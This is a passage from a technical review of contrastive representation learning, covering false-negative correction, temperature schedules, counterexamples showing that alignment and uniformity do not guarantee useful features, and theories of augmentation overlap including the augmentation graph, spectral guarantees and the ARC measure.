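Chuang, Robinson and colleagues (2020), in *Debiased Contrastive Learning*, estimate the contribution of false negatives and subtract it. Let π be the probability that a random item belongs to the anchor's class. The average of e^(s/τ) over all items is then a mixture of the average over classmates, with weight π, and the average over everything else, with weight 1 − π. Solving for the latter gives

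$$G=\frac{1}{1-\pi}\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}e^{s_i/\tau}-\pi\,e^{s_+/\tau}\right)$$

The corrected loss replaces the sum over negatives with M·G. Because the labels are unknown, it uses the anchor's positive as a substitute for other examples of the same class.

Suppose τ = 0.5 and π = 0.1, and one of ten negatives is a classmate with a similarity of 0.8, while the other nine have a similarity of 0. The uncorrected average is 1.40. If the partner's similarity is also 0.8, the correction lowers the average to exactly 1, which is the average over the nine true negatives.

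A second view of the same photograph is usually more similar to the anchor than another photograph of the same class is, so the correction subtracts too much. At τ = 0.1, a second view with a similarity of 0.9 would usually make G negative. Chuang and colleagues keep G at or above e^(−1/τ) to avoid taking the logarithm of a negative number, but at that minimum the negatives hardly affect the loss. Their tests on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 used τ = 0.5, where this problem is much smaller.

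The correction improved SimCLR's accuracy on STL-10 by 4.26 points. On ImageNet-100, where only one negative in a hundred is false, it raised the accuracy of another contrastive method from 73.58% to 74.6%. It also helped on four of six sentence-classification tasks, but accuracy on film reviews fell from 76.8% to 76.2%.

*I-Con* (2025) objects that after the subtraction, the model's softmax values no longer form a true probability distribution, which makes the method hard to extend to clustering or supervised learning. It proposes leaving the softmax unchanged and instead changing the target so that items other than the partner also receive some probability.

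Another approach is to find the false negatives and remove them. In *Discovering Global False Negatives On the Fly for Self-supervised Contrastive Learning*, Balmaseda, Wang and colleagues (2025) learn a similarity threshold for each anchor and drop every negative above it. The threshold rises when more than a chosen share of negatives exceeds it, and falls when fewer do. They set the share to 1% on ImageNet-100 and began removing negatives after 70 of 200 epochs, because similarities are unreliable early in training.

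Linear-probe accuracy rose from 76.55% to 77.59%, and from 34.94% to 37.38% when the classifier had only 0.1% of the labels. But only 48.4% of the removed pairs were false negatives, meaning pairs that shared a class, so it is less certain that removing false negatives explains the gain.

### Changing the temperature during training

The best temperature depends on the task. In Kim and Kim's tests, 0.25 was the best of four values for ten-class image recognition, while 0.5 was best for classifying papers in a citation network. They remove the temperature by replacing s/τ with log((1 + s)/(1 − s)). On the image task, this scored 84.65%, against 84.43% for the best fixed temperature and 80.69% for τ = 0.1. The new function still fixes how much more weight the loss gives to near negatives. For similarities of 0.9 and 0.1, its softmax weights differ by a factor of 15.5, the same as at a temperature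 of 0.29.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning*, raise the temperature as alignment improves:

$$\tau_a=\left[1+\alpha(A-A_0)\right]\tau_0$$

Here A is the average similarity of positive pairs in the batch, and α, A₀ and τ₀ are constants. The reasoning is that a poorly trained network's features still need to be separated, while in a well-trained network an anchor's neighbours are more likely to include false negatives. With τ₀ = 0.1, α = 0.5 and A₀ = 0, the temperature rises from 0.11 to 0.145 as A goes from 0.2 to 0.9.

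On ImageNet, the adaptive temperature raised accuracy from 64.0% to 64.9%. A separate reweighting of the loss gave 65.0%, and the two together gave 65.2%. Some of the gain may come from a higher average temperature, since Huang and colleagues tested no τ₀ between 0.1 and 0.5 on ImageNet-100 and so missed the range where Wang and Liu found the best results.

Chaudhry (2026) gives a theoretical argument for the opposite schedule in *Asymptotic and Finite-Time Guarantees for Langevin-Based Temperature Annealing in InfoNCE*, modelling training as a random process whose noise falls with the temperature. The features converge to a global minimum of the zero-temperature loss if the temperature falls slowly enough, in proportion to 1/log(time), but can get stuck if it falls faster. However, Wang and Liu's networks learned nothing useful from this loss, and its minimum requires only that each partner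 be the anchor's nearest neighbour. Reaching that minimum therefore doesn't guarantee good features, and Chaudhry reports no experiments.

Other methods assign different temperatures to different items. *Not All Semantics are Created Equal* (2023) uses large temperatures for items with common meanings, which have many potential false negatives, and small ones for items with rare meanings.

In *TeMo*, Duka, Schiele and colleagues (2026) set a separate temperature for each pair, from 0.01 for the least similar to 0.05 for the most similar. They trained a model on images and captions, then classified ImageNet photographs by comparing them with the names of the classes. Accuracy was 34.79%, up from 28.00% with the ordinary loss at τ = 0.01. That gain also reflects extra losses that compare images with images and captions with captions.

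Separate tests with a different image encoder measured how often a caption's top match was the right image. On the MSCOCO dataset, the ordinary loss scored 21.64%. Using only pair-specific temperatures from the start lowered this to 18.32%, and phasing them in gradually gave 21.74%, so the new temperatures contributed little by themselves on this test. Adding the extra losses gave 23.28%.

The theory in *Difficult Examples Hurt Unsupervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) implies the opposite, that difficult pairs, which look alike but belong to different classes, should get smaller temperatures. A higher temperature helps keep similar items of the same class close, and a lower one separates those of different classes. The two recommendations conflict only because unlabelled data doesn't show which similar pairs share a class.

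Extra information about the data can determine which temperature to use. *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control* (2026) gives smaller temperatures to negatives that probably come from the anchor's own domain (the same source or setting). The loss then pushes those negatives away harder, which encourages the network to distinguish items by something other than their domain.

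## Why perfect alignment and uniformity do not guarantee useful features

An encoder can have perfect alignment, spread its features as evenly as possible, and still be almost useless to a linear classifier, because neither measure depends on which images it places near each other.

### The argument that the two properties are enough

Wang and Isola gave a reason for wanting each property. It is tempting to join their reasons into an argument that the two together are enough:

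1. Alignment removes irrelevant detail, because views that differ only in crop or colour get the same feature.
2. Uniformity keeps the remaining information, because it spreads different images apart.
3. The class is part of the remaining information, so a linear probe can read it off.

Step 1 holds only for details that the augmentations change. Two photographs of dogs also differ in breed, pose and surroundings, and a perfectly aligned feature can still identify the exact photograph. Identifying one of 50,000 photographs takes about 15.6 bits of information, while identifying one of ten classes takes only 3.3. Uniformity spreads the photographs out regardless of which of those bits matter for the task.

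Step 3 has a more serious gap, because a feature can contain the class in a form that no linear classifier can use, as in the earlier PNG example. Wang and Isola pointed out that a tight cluster on the sphere is easy to cut off from the rest, but this helps only if each class already forms a cluster, and neither alignment nor uniformity requires that. They suggest that future work could prove that connected regions with smooth boundaries are nearly linearly separable on the sphere. Such a proof still wouldn't explain why a class should occupy a connected region.

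### One hundred images on a circle

Suppose an encoder places 100 images, 50 of dogs and 50 of cats, at evenly spaced points on a circle, with all views of an image at the same point. The alignment loss is 0 regardless of which image is at which point, and the uniformity loss depends only on the set of points.

If the dogs fill one half of the circle and the cats the other, a straight line separates them and a linear classifier scores 100%. If dogs and cats alternate instead, any straight line cuts the circle into two arcs, and the numbers of dogs and cats in each arc differ by at most one. A classifier does best when one arc starts and ends with a dog. If that arc holds 25 dogs and 24 cats, the other holds 25 dogs and 26 cats, so calling the first arc "dog" and the second "cat" gets 25 + 26 = 51 of the 100 images right.

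In intermediate cases, the classes alternate in blocks of b images, and the best line classifies 50 + b images correctly. The table's values use t = 2 and include self-pairs.

| Arrangement | Alignment loss | Uniformity loss | Best linear accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each class fills one half of the circle | 0 | −1.58 | 100% |
| Each class fills two opposite quarters | 0 | −1.58 | 75% |
| Classes alternate in blocks of ten | 0 | −1.58 | 60% |
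| Classes alternate image by image | 0 | −1.58 | 51% |
| Each class sits at a single point, opposite the other | 0 | −0.69 | 100% |

The first four rows also have the same contrastive loss, at any temperature and with any number of negatives. The last row has the worst uniformity in the table, yet a linear classifier separates its classes perfectly.

In the alternating arrangement, each point still identifies its image, so a classifier that memorised all 100 positions would make no mistakes. But an image's nearest neighbours belong to the other class, so a classifier that copied the label of the nearest other image would always be wrong.

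Tolerance, the average similarity within a class, would only partly explain the differences in accuracy. It is 0.41 when each class fills half the circle, but 0 in the next three rows, where accuracy ranges from 75% down to 51%.

Strict alternation is a special case, but poor arrangements are far more common than good ones. There are about 10²⁹ ways to choose which 50 points hold the dogs, and only 100 of them put all the dogs in one half of the circle. If the choice is random, the best line classifies about 62% of the points correctly on average. The excess over 50% comes from chance patterns in the labels and shrinks as the number of images grows. With 50,000 images, the average is 50.6%.

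Whether an arrangement is good also depends on the task. Suppose the 100 photographs come from 50 places, with one dog and one cat photographed in each. The encoder orders them by place, so that dogs and cats still alternate but the indoor scenes fill one half of the circle. A linear classifier then separates dogs from cats with 51% accuracy and indoor from outdoor scenes with 100% accuracy. The encoder's alignment and uniformity are the same for both tasks, so they cannot predict this difference.

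### Random placement with many classes

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) stated this kind of failure formally in *Chaos is a Ladder*, and Zhang and colleagues gave a revised version as Proposition 6 of their 2025 paper. The statement concerns N images from K equally common classes, where all views of an image share one feature and these features are scattered at random over the hypersphere. A classifier's accuracy is then at most 1/K + ε, where ε approaches zero as N grows. With ten classes and a large N, that limit is about 10%, the same as guessing.

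The proof uses augmentations so weak that no two images can produce the same view. Alignment then does not constrain where different images lie relative to each other. By the law of large numbers, any region of the sphere contains nearly equal numbers of images from each of the K classes, so a classifier that assigns the region to one class is right about 1/K of the time.

The proposition's claim that the contrastive loss reaches its minimum is exact only in the limit of infinitely many images, because a finite set of random points is not perfectly uniform. The law of large numbers also applies to a region fixed in advance, but a trained classifier's regions depend on the labels. That dependence produced the extra 12 points on the circle with 100 images. The result therefore needs a limit on how flexible the classifier is, which the proof omits.

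Zhang and colleagues use the example to explain a term in their upper bound on classification loss. The bound is the contrastive loss plus several corrections, one of which is

$$2\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(f(x)\mid y)}$$

Here y is the class, and the variance is the average squared distance between a feature and the mean of its class. For features of length one, this variance equals one minus the tolerance. Random placement makes the tolerance nearly zero, so the correction is about 2. In 128 dimensions, with τ = 1 and unlimited negatives, the whole bound is then about 1.0. Guessing scores 0 on this scale and lower is better, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the features do better than guessing.

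### Exchanging the places of images

Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, prove a stronger result. They start from any encoder f*, however good, and show that a bad encoder exists whose contrastive loss is no higher. Their Lemma 4.1 assumes N equally likely images, half in each of two classes, and again that no two images share a view. If the number of dimensions d is small enough compared with N, there is an encoder f̂ with

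$$\mathcal{L}(\hat f)\le\mathcal{L}(f^\star),\qquad \text{error}(\hat f)\ge\frac12-O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d\log N}{N}}\right)$$

The error is that of the best linear classifier, and the O hides a constant factor. The proof has three steps.

It first replaces the features of an image's views with their average. The loss is convex in the similarities, so this averaging cannot raise it.

Next, it shuffles the features among the images, so that the dog in the kitchen, for example, gets the feature that the cat on the sofa had. No shuffle changes the loss, because the loss averages over all pairs of images with equal weight.

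The last step counts labellings to show that some exchange of images leaves no linear classifier accurate. There are nearly 2^N ways to divide N points into two equal classes, but linear classifiers in d dimensions can produce at most about N^d different labellings. For 50,000 images and 128 dimensions, that is roughly 2^2,000 labellings against nearly 2^50,000 divisions. Even if many mistakes are allowed, linear classifiers come close to only a tiny fraction of these divisions. Some division is therefore far from every labelling a linear classifier can produce, and exchanging images can create that division.

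The averaging step does not work on the hypersphere, because the average of several different unit vectors has length less than one. Lemma 4.2 covers this case by also assuming that each view comes from an image and a random draw w, such as a crop position and a colour change. The same draws must be available for every image, and different draws must give different views. The new encoder then gives view w of one image the feature that the old encoder gave view w of another, so the features of an image's views are reassigned as a group. Saunshi and colleagues consider the assumption realistic, since the same random cropping and colour changes apply to every image.

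This construction preserves the alignment and uniformity losses as well as the contrastive loss, because it changes neither the average distance between positive pairs nor the overall distribution of features. Under the assumptions of Lemma 4.2, every successful encoder therefore has a nearly useless counterpart with exactly the same alignment and uniformity losses. A stricter threshold on either loss cannot exclude the counterpart without also excluding the successful encoder.

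Suppose a theorem bounds classification error using only the contrastive loss, the data, the augmentations and the number of dimensions. Saunshi and colleagues conclude that if no images share views, the theorem must allow an error close to one half, because it applies equally to the good encoder and the bad one.

### Why the number of dimensions matters

For N = 50,000 and d = 128, the square root in Lemma 4.1 is about 0.17 ignoring constants, which would make the error at least 33%. The constants in the proof reduce 0.17 to 0.12, so the error is at least 38%. The table shows the corresponding limit for other sizes as the highest accuracy any linear classifier could reach on the bad encoder.

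| Number of images | Dimensions | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 128 | 62% |
| 50,000 | 2,048 | 97% |
| 1.28 million (about the size of ImageNet) | 2,048 | 61% |
| 1 billion | 128 | 50.1% |

Extra dimensions make it easier for a linear classifier to fit arbitrary labels. With 2,048 dimensions, the number that SimCLR keeps after training, the result gives almost no information for 50,000 images. In the extreme case, where 100 images are mapped to the corners of a simplex in 99 dimensions, a linear classifier can reproduce any labelling of them.

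But that would be memorisation and would not help with the 101st image. In the lemma, N counts every image that could occur, not just those in a training set. The number of possible photographs is enormous, so the last row of the table is probably closer to the practical case than the second row.

### The assumption that images never share a view

Both the random placement and the exchange of images require that different images never produce the same view. Suppose that in the alternating arrangement, two dog images on either side of a cat image can both produce the same close-up of fur. The encoder gives that close-up a single feature. Perfect alignment gives all views of an image the same feature, so every view of both dog images must share the close-up's feature, and the cat image can no longer lie between them.

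The exchange fails for the same reason. Moving the two dogs to different places would require their shared close-up to have two different features at once. Such augmentation overlap, which the next section covers, can exclude the bad arrangements if it links images of the same class.

Saunshi and colleagues tested how often SimCLR's augmentations produce overlapping views on CIFAR-10. For each class, they trained a network to identify which of the class's 5,000 images a view came from. The networks were right on more than 99.5% of new views, so nearly all views contain enough detail to identify their source. The assumption of no overlap is therefore close to true for this dataset, although the few remaining views could still link some images.

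### What the 2020 paper claimed

One defence of Wang and Isola is that they never claimed the two properties were sufficient. They call both "necessary for a good representation" and report "strong agreement" between them and performance on later tasks. Theorem 1 links the contrastive loss to alignment and uniformity but does not link either property to classification accuracy, so the counterexamples do not contradict anything the paper proves.

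This defence is correct, but it implies that the two properties alone do not explain why contrastive features suit classification. It also means that the agreement was observed in particular encoders and might not hold under other conditions. Wang and Isola do not list augmentations among the settings they varied. When Zhang and colleagues varied SimCLR's augmentations on CIFAR-10, accuracy ranged from about 40% to 80%, while the contrastive loss mostly stayed between 4.8 and 5.0.

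Uniformity is also necessary only in a narrow sense. On the circle, the arrangement with the worst uniformity still gives perfect accuracy, so a good encoder has to avoid complete collapse but doesn't have to spread its features evenly.

### Whether training finds bad arrangements

Another defence is that bad arrangements are possible in theory but training does not produce them. Exchanging images at random ignores what they look like, whereas real networks often give similar images similar features. If training does avoid bad arrangements, the two measures could still be reliable for the encoders people train.

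Saunshi and colleagues added a few pseudorandom pixels to each CIFAR-10 image that uniquely identified it, so no two images shared a view. A ResNet-18 still learned features that worked well for classification, although its contrastive loss stayed far from the minimum.

Two other architectures, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer (a network built from simple fully connected layers), reached a much lower contrastive loss on the same images, but their accuracy was close to chance. Saunshi and colleagues measured both loss and accuracy on images outside the training set, so ordinary overfitting does not explain the result.

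The same failure occurred on text without added identifiers. Saunshi and colleagues trained three kinds of network on news articles from four topics, making each view by randomly deleting 30% of the words. A simple model that averages word vectors reached about 90% classification accuracy. A transformer achieved a very low contrastive loss but failed at classification. In a two-dimensional version, ordinary training produced the pattern described in the lemmas, with the transformer mapping views of an article close together but giving articles on different topics nearly the same distribution of features.

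Bad solutions also exist for ResNets with SimCLR's usual augmentations. Saunshi and colleagues found encoders with low contrastive loss and poor accuracy by slightly changing the network and steering training away from the class labels. The experiment shows that such networks can represent a bad arrangement, although all three image architectures performed well with the usual training.

Gradient descent is not guaranteed to escape these arrangements either. In *Dynamics Over Landscape*, Calder and Lee (2025) point out that once an encoder ignores the augmentations, the loss no longer depends on the distribution of the original data. They prove that many symmetric arrangements are stationary points, where the gradient is zero, regardless of which images lie where. The alternating circle is one example. An encoder that started there would stay there, so whether training produces useful features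 must depend on the path it takes from its actual starting point.

Under this defence, the explanation therefore has to include the network and the training method, which alignment and uniformity leave out. Calder and Lee identify a condition on the training process under which classes separate, given a strong assumption about how augmentations connect the data. In their experiments on shapes, images, text and differential equations, this condition developed before the classes separated, but they leave open why training produces it. *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning* (2022) proves guarantees that depend on the architecture, but lists as open questions how to extend the analysis to InfoNCE and how the optimiser affects the learned features.

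## How overlapping augmentations can bring a class together

If different images of a class can produce the same view, then pulling positive pairs together also pulls those images together. This mechanism, called augmentation overlap, gives a reason for images of one class to have similar features, which alignment and uniformity alone do not. The argument is mathematically valid, but views of real photographs seldom match exactly, so it must also assume that the network gives similar views similar features.

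### The first guarantee

Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues proved in *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2019) that a low contrastive loss implies good classification if the two members of a positive pair are independent given their class. For the class "dog", such a pair would be two unrelated photographs of dogs rather than two crops of one photograph.

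Their proof uses a simple classifier, the mean classifier. It averages the features of each class and assigns a new item to the class whose mean has the highest dot product with the item's feature. Contrastive training compares an anchor with one random member of its own class and with random members of other classes. Replacing those random members with their class means turns the contrastive task into the classification task. Because the loss is convex, this averaging cannot raise it. With a single negative, the result is

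$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}\le\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}}-p}{1-p}$$

where p is the probability that the negative comes from the anchor's own class, and the classification loss is an average over pairs of classes. Both losses use a scale on which a tie between the two options costs 1. With ten equally common classes, p is 0.1, so a contrastive loss of 0.3 guarantees a classification loss of at most 0.22.

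The guarantee gets worse as the number of negatives M grows, because false negatives become more likely. If M is much smaller than the number of classes, the bound penalizes the spread of features within each class, with a weight of roughly M divided by the number of classes. For large M, Zhang and colleagues' version of the bound includes a factor equal to the inverse of the probability that no negative shares the anchor's class. With ten classes, this factor is 2.9 for ten negatives, about 38,000 for 100 and about 500 billion for 256.

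Arora and colleagues thought this reflected a real danger. In one of their examples, an encoder separates two classes perfectly, but the two points in each class lie far apart in an irrelevant direction. False negatives raise its contrastive loss above that of an encoder that maps everything to zero, so if these were the only two options, minimizing the loss would select the useless one. In their experiments, adding negatives also stopped helping after a point. But SimCLR and similar methods do well with thousands of negatives, which the bound can't explain.

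The experiments also show that the guarantee implies little for tasks with many classes. Arora and colleagues used labels to draw both members of each pair from the same class, so the independence assumption held by construction. On CIFAR-100, a linear classifier then separated two random classes with 93.2% accuracy on average, but reached only 36.9% when choosing among all 100. A mean classifier on features trained with labels reached 95.9% and 69.9% on the same tasks.

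### Why independence is unrealistic

Two crops of one photograph share much more than their class. If one crop shows a brown dog on a lawn at dusk, the other probably shows brown fur, grass or evening light, none of which the label "dog" predicts.

Zhang and colleagues tried to measure this dependence on CIFAR-10. They used the similarities between an encoder's features to estimate how often two views form a pair within a class. True pairs were 3.83 times as probable as independence would imply. This estimate is rough, because cosine similarities are not probabilities and SimCLR had trained the encoder to make true pairs similar, but true pairs are almost certainly more probable than independence would imply.

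*Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (2024) defends the independence assumption by arguing that it is more plausible within a fine-grained class, such as one type of car. Narrower classes account for some of the detail that two crops share, but crops of the same car still have its paint and background in common. Independence holds exactly only when each photograph is its own class, and a guarantee about such classes does not help to recognise cars.

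### A bound that improves with more negatives

Zhang and colleagues first fixed the problem with negatives while keeping the independence assumption. They subtract log M from the contrastive loss and the logarithm of the number of classes from the mean classifier's loss, so that the two are comparable. On this scale, features that carry no information about the class score 0, and no encoder can score below −1. With τ = 1, they state that

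$$\bar{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{class}}\le\bar{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{contr}}+\frac{e}{\sqrt{M}}$$

The error e/√M is 0.17 for 256 negatives and 0.01 for 65,536. The paper compares this with an earlier bound, whose error stays at 0.87 however many negatives there are.

The improvement comes from treating the negatives as a random sample from all classes. The mean classifier compares each item with the means of all classes, including its own, and the negatives are used to estimate that comparison. A larger sample gives a better estimate. False negatives belong in the sample because they come from the item's own class, which is part of the comparison. Under this bound they therefore do no harm, although Zhang and colleagues note that choosing negatives carefully might still improve training.

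The size of the error depends on the temperature. At τ = 1, the exponentials in the loss vary only between 0.37 and 2.7, so a few hundred negatives estimate their average well. At SimCLR's temperature of 0.1, they vary between 0.00005 and 22,000, and the same proof would give a constant of more than 200 million in place of e. The bound helps explain why more negatives can help, but it is too loose to give a useful estimate of the error in most real training runs.

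### The augmentation graph

Without independence, the bound includes the within-class variation term from the previous section, which is large when images are placed randomly. To control this term, Zhang and colleagues use an augmentation graph. Each image in the dataset is a point in the graph, and a line joins two images if augmentation can turn them into the same image.

Suppose cropping and random colour changes can turn photos of a red car and a blue car into the same close-up of a tyre. Alignment pulls the close-up towards the other views of both cars, because it forms positive pairs with them. If every positive pair ends up within a distance ε, any view of the red car is within 2ε of any view of the blue car, even though training never paired them and may have used them as negatives.

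Images can also be linked through other images. The blue car might share a view of a headlight with a van, and the van a view of a windscreen with a lorry. Each link adds at most ε to the distance, so the chain limits how far apart the red car and the lorry can be. If chains connect every image in a class, good alignment brings the whole class together. Uniformity can then no longer scatter the images of a class, as it did in the counterexamples, and can only push separate classes apart.

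Chains of overlapping augmentations can also wrongly join different classes. If a close-up of grass could come from a photograph of a dog or of a cow, alignment pulls the representations of the two photographs together. One such link between each pair of classes would be enough for perfect alignment to collapse the whole dataset to a single point.

Theorem 10 of Zhang and colleagues turns this into a two-sided bound:

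$$\bar{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{contr}}-\left(2+\frac{D\varepsilon}{2}\right)D\varepsilon-4\sqrt{\alpha}-\frac{e}{\sqrt{M}}\;\le\;\bar{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{class}}\;\le\;\bar{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{contr}}+2D\varepsilon+4\sqrt{\alpha}+\frac{e}{\sqrt{M}}$$

- D is the largest number of links needed to get from one image to another in the same class.
- ε is the largest distance between the features of any positive pair.
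- α is the probability that the two views in a positive pair have different labels, for example because one crop of a street scene shows a car and the other a dog.

With D = 2, ε = 0.05, no label changes and 65,536 negatives, the classification loss is at most 0.21 above the contrastive loss and at most 0.22 below it. If alignment is perfect, the size of D doesn't matter as long as it is finite. If there are also no label changes and unlimited negatives, the two losses are equal.

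The table shows how the upper error depends on each quantity when M = 65,536. If that error is 1 or more, there is no guarantee of doing better than guessing, because the contrastive loss can't fall below −1.

| D | ε | α | Upper error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0 | 2.73 |

The last row uses a realistic distance. An ε of 0.05 requires every positive pair to have a cosine of at least 0.9987, but the MoCo v2 encoder in the earlier CIFAR-100 table had an average cosine of 0.77, which corresponds to a distance of 0.68. Its worst pairs must be even further apart. For encoders like this one, the theorem shows what matters but does not guarantee good accuracy.

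The proof also includes one step of ε per link, but a chain of D links takes D + 1 steps between views, just as the single link in the tyre example takes two. The error in the first row should therefore strictly be 0.31.

### The spectral guarantee

HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021) had already proved a guarantee without assuming independence, in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*. The points in their graph are views rather than images, and each line is weighted by the probability that training draws its two views as a positive pair. The graph includes every view of every image that could occur, not just those in a training set.

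They then replace InfoNCE with the spectral contrastive loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{spec}}(f)=-2\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)^\top f(y)\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(x)^\top f(x^-)\right)^2\right]$$

The first part rewards similar features for positive pairs. The second pushes the features of independent views towards right angles. This loss is useful because it equals, up to a constant, the error in reconstructing the graph from the features:

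$$\sum_{x,x'}\left(\frac{w_{xx'}}{\sqrt{w_x w_{x'}}}-\sqrt{w_x w_{x'}}\,f(x)^\top f(x')\right)^2$$

Here w with two subscripts is the weight of the line between two views, and w with one subscript is the total weight at a view. By a classical result, the best reconstruction in m dimensions uses the m leading eigenvectors of the matrix of weights. Spectral clustering, an older method for dividing a graph into groups, uses the same eigenvectors. Contrastive training with this loss is therefore a way to do spectral clustering on a graph far too large to write down.

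Suppose the graph has two separate pieces of equal size, one with all views of cars and one with all views of dogs. With two-dimensional features, the loss reaches its minimum of −2 when all car views share one vector of length √2 and all dog views share another of the same length at right angles to it. A linear classifier can then separate cars from dogs without error.

Real classes are not perfectly separate, so the theorem uses two measures of the graph. One is α, here the error rate of the best possible classifier that sees only a single view. The other, ρ, measures how hard it is to cut the graph into m/2 parts. For any such division, one can calculate the share of each part's weight that crosses to other parts, and take the worst part. The lowest achievable value is ρ. For an encoder that minimises the loss, and with at least twice as many dimensions as classes, the linear-probe error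 is at most about

$$\frac{\alpha}{\rho^2}$$

apart from constants and logarithms. If α = 0.0001 and ρ = 0.1, this is 1%. If ρ is only 0.01, it is 100%, and the guarantee is empty.

The proof treats the correct labels as a vector with one entry for each view. Positive pairs rarely have different labels, so the entries rarely differ between views joined by heavily weighted lines. Such a vector is close to a weighted sum of the leading eigenvectors, with an error that depends on α and ρ. The features span the same eigenvectors, so a weighted sum of the features also comes close to the labels.

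Both accounts rely on overlap, but under different conditions. Zhang and colleagues cover InfoNCE and any sufficiently aligned encoder, provided that chains connect each whole class. HaoChen and colleagues cover only encoders that minimise or nearly minimise the loss they propose, but they allow a class to consist of separate pieces. Bulldogs and poodles, for instance, need no chain between them as long as the representation has enough dimensions for every piece. A weighted graph also reflects training better, because a shared view that occurs once in a billion draws counts as a full link in the unweighted graph but barely affects an average loss.

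The dimension requirement restricts the spectral guarantee. SimCLR's loss acts on 128 numbers, so the guarantee would cover at most 64 classes, far fewer than ImageNet's 1,000. Zhang and colleagues point out that the guarantee's formula becomes 0/0 when there are too few dimensions or no overlap, whereas their formula does not depend on the number of dimensions. Without overlap, though, their theorem doesn't apply either, because no chains connect the images.

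A calculation by Cheng and colleagues shows the same grouping in the gradient of a simplified contrastive loss. Training pulls two views together in proportion to

$$\mathbb{E}[A_iA_j]-\mathbb{E}[A_i]\,\mathbb{E}[A_j]$$

where Aᵢ is the probability that a randomly chosen image produces view i. This is the covariance of the two probabilities. Suppose half the images are cars, each of which produces a tyre view and a headlight view with probability 0.2, and half are dogs, each of which produces a paw view with probability 0.2. For tyre and headlight the covariance is 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01, so they attract. For tyre and paw it is 0 − 0.01 = −0.01, so they repel.

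### How strong the augmentations should be

If overlapping augmentations bring a class together, they should work best at an intermediate strength, because very weak ones create no links between images and very strong ones link images from different classes. Zhang and colleagues first checked this on artificial data, with two classes on separate patches of a sphere and random noise as the augmentation. As the noise increased, accuracy rose and then fell to 50%, the same as guessing. It peaked at a strength where no links connected the two classes and any two images of the same class were at most two links apart.

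They then trained encoders on CIFAR-10 with different crop sizes.

| Share of the image that each crop keeps | Accuracy | Links in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| 99–100% | 25% | Most images have none |
| 8–100% | 75% | 96.4% within a class |
| 1–3% | 29% | 87.6% between classes |

With ten equally common classes, about 90% of random links between images would cross between classes. The tiniest crops therefore produce a nearly random graph, while suitable crops produce one that follows the classes closely.

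However, these links are based on similar features, not exact overlap between views. Zhang and colleagues made 20 views of each image, computed their features with a pretrained encoder, and linked two images if their closest views had nearly the same features. An encoder that has already learned to group cars will produce many links between cars whether or not any two cars share a view. The accuracy figures are solid evidence that crop size matters, but the 96.4% may partly reflect the grouping that the encoder learned in training rather than the overlap that made that learning possible.

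Their theory also suggests why methods use crops and colour changes instead of plain noise. In few dimensions, images in a large dataset have close neighbours, so a little noise is enough to link them. The required noise depends on the number of images N through the factor (log N/N²)^(1/d), where d is the number of input dimensions. With 5,000 images, this factor is 0.0006 in two dimensions but 0.995 in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. In 3,072 dimensions, adding images hardly reduces the noise needed, and noise strong enough to link two cars would also make them unrecognisable. A crop can remove most of what distinguishes two cars while leaving a recognisable tyre.

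Stronger augmentation shortens chains, which lowers D, but it also makes positive pairs harder to align, which raises ε. If D falls from 4 to 2 while ε doubles, the bound doesn't change.

Liu, Tang and Liu (2024), in *Perfect Alignment May be Poisonous to Graph Contrastive Learning*, found evidence against the gathering mechanism in network data, such as networks of products and of co-authors. Their encoders compute a feature for each node, and the augmentation randomly deletes connections and node attributes. As they deleted more, accuracy at first improved, and nodes moved sharply away from the centres of other classes but no closer to the centre of their own. They suggest that when positive pairs are hard to align, training lowers its loss mainly by pushing negatives apart, and most negatives belong to other classes. Deleting too much still harmed accuracy.

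They also derive a lower bound on the classification loss that falls as alignment gets worse. They concede that this shows only that a lower loss is possible, not that it will happen. The measured distances are stronger evidence. But deleting connections is very different from cropping a photograph, so photographs of the same class may well gather more closely.

### ARC, a measure of overlap without labels

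Zhang and colleagues used overlap to predict accuracy without labels. Their measure starts with a confusion ratio, which is the share of views that are confused. A view of an image is confused if the nearest view of any other image is at least as close to it as the furthest view of the same image.

The confusion ratio can't be used alone, because it keeps rising with the strength of the augmentation while accuracy rises and then falls. What matters more is how far training resolves the confusion. ARC, short for average relative confusion, therefore compares the end of training with the start:

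$$\text{ARC}=\frac{1-\text{confusion ratio at the end}}{1-\text{confusion ratio at the start}}$$

If training reduces the ratio from 0.9 to 0.4, ARC is (1 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.9) = 6. With very weak augmentations, the ratio might start at 0.05 and fall to 0, giving an ARC of only 1.05. With excessively strong ones, it might fall from 0.98 to 0.95, giving an ARC of 2.5. A high ARC therefore requires augmentations that make different images hard to tell apart at first and a network that can learn to separate them.

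The original measure depends on the single furthest and nearest views, so one odd crop can distort it. A generalised version can use means or medians instead. Zhang and colleagues found that its correlation with linear-probe accuracy was 0.954 across 33 encoders, trained with 12 crop settings, 10 colour settings and 11 combinations of augmentations. Another label-free measure, the accuracy of predicting how far an image had been rotated, had a correlation of 0.905 and required training an extra classifier. With only 33 encoders, the difference may be partly due to chance. ARC also rose and fell with accuracy on ImageNet.

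The CIFAR-10 encoders differed only in their augmentations, so although ARC looks like a good way to choose a crop size, these tests don't show whether it can compare different architectures. Like the links in the cropping experiment, ARC measures closeness in feature space.

### The objection that views rarely overlap

The identification test from the previous section is more direct evidence about exact overlap. If two images share a view, nobody can tell from that view which image it came from, but Saunshi and colleagues' networks identified the correct CIFAR-10 image for more than 99.5% of new views. Accuracy was just as high with weaker sets of augmentations as with SimCLR's full set.

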